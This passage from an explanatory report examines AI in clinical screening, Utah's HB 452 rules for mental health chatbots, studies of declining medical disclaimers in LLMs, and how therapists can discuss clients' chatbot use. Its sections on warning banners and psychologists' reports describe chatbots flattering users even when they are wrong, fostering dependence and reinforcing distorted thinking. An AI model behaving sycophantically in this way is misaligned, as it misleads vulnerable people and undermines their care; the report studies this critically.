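Neither trial had a group in which AI worked without a clinician, so neither shows how much human oversight improved safety. The Kenyan trial measured the effect of giving clinicians AI support. The Swedish trial removed the second radiologist from most scans and added AI scores and marks, so its results can't separate the effects of these changes. Gommers correctly says in the ecancer report that the Swedish study doesn't support replacing professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist still had to read each scan. But the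 trial also doesn't show that replacing them would fail.

Earlier studies allow a rough estimate of how many cancers were found in the Swedish scans that only one radiologist read. Lång and colleagues cite studies of the same software in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that held in the trial, 34 to 44 of the 338 cancers had lower scores and would have been missed at screening if nobody had read low-scoring scans. That is about one cancer in every 1,100 to 1,400 such scans. Finding them depends on radiologists staying alert through more than a thousand normal scans for each cancer, and the estimate doesn't settle whether this is a good use of their time.

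Researchers could learn more by having radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan this way. Scans with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them. This design lets researchers count the cancers that each reader, including the AI, would have flagged alone. That gives a hospital much better grounds for deciding which reader it can do without, although the design doesn't save any readings during the study.

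### How far this carries to counselling

A biopsy can confirm whether a suspicious area on a mammogram is cancer, but no comparable test shows whether a counsellor should have asked about a client's marriage instead of their sleep. Two good therapists might treat the same client differently and both help. Even in Penda's clinics, where guidelines cover many common illnesses, trained physicians had trouble agreeing on what counted as an error. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit for AI in breast screening and colonoscopy. It separates the reading of images from open-ended clinical reasoning, and counselling is much closer to the latter.

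Asking clients how they feel would only partly solve this. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of Penda's patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A therapy client may similarly be happy with a therapist who never raises a difficult subject.

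Background checks could still work for omissions that therapists can define in advance. If a note mentions suicidal thoughts but doesn't say whether the client has a plan, software could easily flag the omission, and the therapist could ask. But therapists usually write notes after the client has left, and Penda found that warnings are most useful before the clinician has settled the next steps with the patient. A flag the same afternoon could prompt a phone call, while a pop-up during the session would probably distract the therapist and the client. In Illinois, the software would also have to report what the note omits without inferring the client's mental state.

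The Swedish method suggests another use, in which every client keeps a therapist whatever their AI score, and the score helps decide which cases a supervisor also reviews. But the mammography software was trained on more than 200,000 examinations, including over 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers, and counselling has no equivalent record of confirmed mistakes. A clinic would therefore also need to send the supervisor a random sample of low-scoring cases to find out what the score misses.

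It would be extremely difficult to test whether such a system prevents suicides, because they are much rarer than the treatment failures that Penda's trial was too small to study well. A more realistic trial could randomise therapists to work with or without the flags and count how often they leave out essential questions about risk. Raters would first have to agree on a list of those questions, and should then check for them in recordings of the sessions, since a therapist can avoid a flag by improving only the note.

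## Disclaimers on chatbots that clients use between sessions

In the Kenyan and Swedish projects, a clinician saw every patient or scan. When a client writes to a chatbot between sessions, no clinician checks the exchange, and often the client has only a short notice on the screen instead.

Psychologists report both good and bad results. In the American Psychological Association's 2026 survey, summarised by epocrates, 68% of psychologists whose patients used AI in this way said those patients felt supported or validated, and 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. But 36% reported patients who had become dependent on a chatbot, and 15% reported patients with distorted thinking or delusions. These are shares of psychologists, not patients, so the 36% includes any psychologist with even one dependent patient in a large caseload. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited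 completed the survey, and those with a striking case may have been more willing to respond.

### What the two notices are for

The notice "I am an AI" corrects the mistaken belief that a person is replying. Someone who thinks a counsellor is typing may expect that counsellor to remember them or to call for help in an emergency. The notice "this does not replace professional care" is about how to use the reply, and should lead people to take serious problems elsewhere.

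Neither notice fits a client in therapy very well. Someone who installs a companion app usually knows that it is software. A client who sees a therapist already has professional care, and so may think the second notice is meant for other people. The notice "Your therapist cannot see this conversation" would often be more useful. If the therapist recommended the chatbot, the client may assume that the therapist has vetted it, and give the recommendation more weight than the disclaimer.

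App makers have not always put the second notice where clients would see it. Of the 29 apps in *Functionality of Top-Rated Mobile Apps for Depression*, 19 had such a notice, but 11 of those 19 showed it only in their terms of use. A later review of mental health chatbot apps, *Scope, Characteristics, Behavior Change Techniques, and Quality of Conversational Agents*, found such a notice in 17 of 18 apps.

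### Utah's HB 452

Utah requires the first notice by law. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025, HB 452) took effect on 7 May 2025. It covers mental health chatbots, which it defines by two conditions. The chatbot must use generative AI to hold conversations similar to a client's confidential talks with a licensed therapist. In addition, either the supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or a reasonable person would believe that it can. Apps that only deliver scripted exercises, or only match people with human therapists, are exempt.

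A company can't avoid the law just by leaving the word "therapy" out of its advertising. But the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that no reasonable person would expect treatment from it, and the statute has no test for deciding whether that is true.

The chatbot must clearly disclose that it is AI and not a human:

- before the user can access its features;
- at the start of any interaction if the user has not opened it in the previous seven days;
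- whenever the user asks whether AI is involved.

If the first rule applies only to new users, someone who opens the chatbot daily for a year will see one compulsory notice, unless they ask, while someone who opens it every eighth day will see about 46. The heaviest users, who may be the most likely to become dependent, therefore get the fewest notices. HB 452 doesn't require any chatbot to state that it is no substitute for professional care.

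The limits on data protect clients even if they don't read the disclaimers. A supplier may not sell or share a user's identifiable health information or what the user has typed. However, it may share health information if a health care provider requests it with the user's consent, if the user asks for it to go to a health plan, or if a contractor needs it to keep the chatbot working. In the last case, the supplier and the contractor must both follow federal health privacy rules.

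In Utah, the chatbot may advertise a product during a conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The supplier may not use what people type to choose or tailor advertisements for other products, so a client who writes that she can't sleep should not see an advertisement for sleeping tablets because of it. The chatbot may still recommend therapy, including with a specific licensed professional. The state's consumer protection division can fine suppliers up to $2,500 per violation, a quarter of the maximum in Illinois.

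HB 452 also gives companies a defence if the state accuses them of breaking its rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct, which include practising without a licence. To use it, a supplier must have filed a written safety policy with the state and complied with it at the time of the alleged violation. It must also keep records of the chatbot's underlying models, training data and privacy practices. Among other things, the policy must describe how the supplier:

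- involves licensed therapists in development and review;
- tests, before release and regularly afterwards, that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist;
- responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm;
- puts users' mental health and safety before engagement figures or profit;
- ensures that users understand they are dealing with AI, and what it can and cannot do.

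The last item goes well beyond disclosure. A company can display a notice without knowing whether anyone has understood it, but it would need some kind of check to ensure understanding, such as a short question before the first chat. The testing requirement is also demanding, but it is vague because the statute gives no rate of harm in ordinary therapy for comparison.

The defence doesn't cover breaches of the disclosure, data or advertising rules. Filing a policy is optional, and the statute doesn't require the state to assess the policies it receives, so a therapist can't treat a filed policy as official approval of the chatbot.

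### Fewer disclaimers, but many referrals

Where laws like Utah's don't apply, makers largely decide what their chatbots disclose. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often LLMs attached medical disclaimers. Between February and April 2025, they asked each model 500 questions that people commonly search for online, 100 of them about mental health, and repeated each question three times in total. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly stated the model's limits, for example that it was not qualified to give medical advice, so simply telling the user to see a doctor did not count.

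| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Disclaimers declined especially steeply in answers about mental health. The only 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, attached one to 80.7% of these answers. Of the four 2025 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash attached any to mental health answers, and its rate across all questions was 2.1%. For questions about medical images, the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% with 2023 models to 1.05% with 2025 models.

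The yearly averages depend heavily on which models Sharma and colleagues included. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, still attached disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers. The researchers also accessed the models through programming interfaces, so they didn't count any fixed notice a chat app shows around the reply.

Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 replies, 97% indicated that the user should consult a professional. Grok 3, which had attached no disclaimers in the earlier study, explicitly or urgently advised seeing a professional in 89% of its replies. The two studies used different questions, but the contrast suggests that a model can stop describing its own limits and still advise people to see a doctor.

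A referral may be more useful than a disclaimer because it gives the reader something to do. But GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 also gave explicit referrals for most low-urgency questions, even though raters had judged self-care or a delayed appointment sufficient. People who get the same advice about a mild rash and a serious symptom may learn to ignore it. The models partly avoided this problem by recommending urgent care more often for the most urgent questions.

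These results don't transfer easily to therapy clients. Only 15 of the 227 questions were psychiatric, and Reis and colleagues excluded people who were already receiving treatment for the problem. Newer models have also replaced those in both studies, so neither shows what a client will see in December 2026.

### What notices change

The loss of disclaimers matters only if they work. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three notices in a study of 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real conflict in their life with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as justified, to imitate sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with people even when they are wrong. The notice stayed in a banner above the chat throughout, and a comparison group saw no banner.

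The table shows the differences from that comparison group in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Likelihood of using it again | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | No significant change | No significant change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
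| The same, plus a warning of harm to relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

None of the changes in the last two columns was statistically significant. The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measure, probably because it told people what they already knew. The stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less but didn't reliably change how they judged their own behaviour.

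The study's title is a little too definite, however. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. The confidence intervals for the two stronger warnings included reductions of 0.19 and 0.20 in people's belief that they were in the right, so a small useful effect is still possible.

Medical disclaimers have had mixed results. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 invented chatbot replies, seven of which carried a disclaimer. The share who said they would seek a second opinion after reading a disclaimer ranged from 50.4%, for accurate advice about a rash, to 88.7%, for a reply that told someone to ignore their heartburn. But 76.5% had recognised the heartburn advice as inaccurate, so they may have wanted a second opinion because the advice was bad. The researchers didn't vary the disclaimer independently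 of the advice, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

A disclaimer can make advice seem more credible. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, some people who tried medical voice assistants thought the disclaimer made the assistants seem more professional, and one said that "real companies always have a disclaimer". Another participant found the advice more credible without it.

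All these results are based on what people reported, not on what they did afterwards. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small exploratory study of 52 people, participants rated how much a disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Participants reported moderate influence even without a disclaimer, so such ratings are poor evidence of a real disclaimer's effect.

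Todkar interprets the weak response to banners as a sign that people stop seeing them, but neither that study nor the other two experiments measured whether participants noticed or remembered the notices. Lyell and colleagues did observe behaviour in their prescribing study, where participants made many errors despite an explicit instruction to double-check. For mental health chatbots, a company could randomly show the notice to half its users, test their recall a week later, and count how many in each half contacted a therapist or crisis line through the app.

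### Could reminders do harm?

Some laws, including those in New York and California, require chatbots to remind people regularly that they are not talking to a human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper that these reminders could hurt isolated people, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

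They first observe that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it can't judge them or spread gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder could therefore strengthen the bond it is meant to weaken. It could also cause distress, since some people who feel supported by a chatbot are sad that it isn't human. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, a reminder could encourage someone to try to join the chatbot by ending their life. They cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot.

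There is good evidence that people can know a chatbot is artificial and still be emotionally affected by it. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a user of the companion app Replika knows "in the back of my head" that the companion is an AI, yet is happy with it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found that knowing a companion was artificial did not protect teenagers from guilt, grief or distress. The evidence that reminders cause harm is much weaker. One tragic message shows what a person was thinking, but not that a reminder prompted the thought.

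*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* argues that a single disclaimer may not be enough, because people naturally attribute a mind to fluent software, and suggests reminders during emotionally charged exchanges. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who disclosed more about themselves to companion chatbots had lower well-being, and recommends stating explicitly that the chatbot has no feelings and cannot replace human care. That correlation doesn't show that chatbots caused the lower well-being, because unhappy people may have more to disclose.

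In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who saw the plain AI banner felt no less understood or cared for than those who saw none, which is some reassurance for defenders of reminders. But the participants were online volunteers discussing a single conflict, the researchers didn't measure distress, and a fixed banner is less intrusive than a message that interrupts a confession.

The main disagreement is about when disclaimers should appear. A reminder in the middle of an emotional conversation might restore some perspective or feel like a rejection, and nobody should assume either without a trial. Utah's schedule mostly avoids this problem because its notices come before a conversation, except when the user asks whether they are talking to an AI. The chatbot should then answer honestly and, if the user is in distress, also offer a way to reach a person.

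### What a practitioner can ask and agree

A therapist can find out how a particular client uses the chatbot, which no standard notice can do. The American Psychological Association's November 2025 health advisory urges clinicians to ask about this proactively, as Medindia reports. A paper in JAMA Psychiatry also calls such conversations essential. Co-author Shaddy Saba compares them to asking about substance use and recommends asking without judgement (InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises*), since clients who expect disapproval may hide their use.

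Some practitioners may prefer to start with a form. Cami Winkelspecht, a psychologist in Delaware who works mainly with children and adolescents, told Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026) that she was considering adding questions about AI to the one new clients complete. An international group of clinicians has developed a framework for the conversation, described by ADAA, the Anxiety and Depression Association of America, which includes the "dose" of chatbot use. In practice, a therapist might ask:

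- When do you use it, and for how long?
- What do you tell it that you haven't told me or anyone else?
- What did it suggest last time, and what did you do next?
- Does it ever disagree with you?
- How do you feel when you can't use it?

Therapists can learn more about a chatbot's influence by asking what the client did after talking to it than by asking whether the client trusts it. In the experiment on sycophancy, trust fell without a reliable change in how people judged themselves. If a client has argued with her sister and the chatbot has told her every night that she was right, the therapist can read one of the exchanges with her and ask how her sister would describe the quarrel. The psychiatrist Tom Insel told Michigan Public that talking to a chatbot about mental health is "the opposite of therapy", because therapy should challenge people.

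The therapist and client can then agree on what the chatbot is for. Practising skills, doing homework and tracking symptoms between sessions are generally acceptable uses under professional advice. A client can also ask the chatbot to challenge their thinking, and bring any health information it provides to the next appointment. If the client is losing sleep to late-night chats, a fixed stopping time is more practical than a promise to use the chatbot less. They should also discuss which details to leave out of the chats, since many consumer chatbots fall outside health privacy law.

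Insisting to an isolated client that the chatbot is only a machine may cause the distress that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear. It would probably be better for the therapist to ask what the client gets from the chatbot and help them find some of that elsewhere before asking them to give it up. Local law also matters if the therapist wants to recommend a chatbot. In Illinois, for example, therapists may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients.

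The most important agreement is about emergencies. The therapist should make clear that nobody at the practice reads the chats and that the client should not rely on a chatbot when thinking about suicide. Together they can write down whom to call instead, including a crisis line that answers at night, and save the numbers in the client's phone. A chatbot's advice to "contact a professional" is much easier to follow at night if the client already knows whom to call.
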